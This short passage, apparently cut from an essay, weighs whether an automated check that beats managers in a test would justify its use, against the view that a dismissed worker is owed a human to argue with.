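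If an automated check did better than the managers in such a test, Anthropic's case for using one would be stronger. Many supporters of human decisions would still object to letting it decide a dismissal, whatever its catch rate, because they believe an employer owes the worker somebody to argue with.
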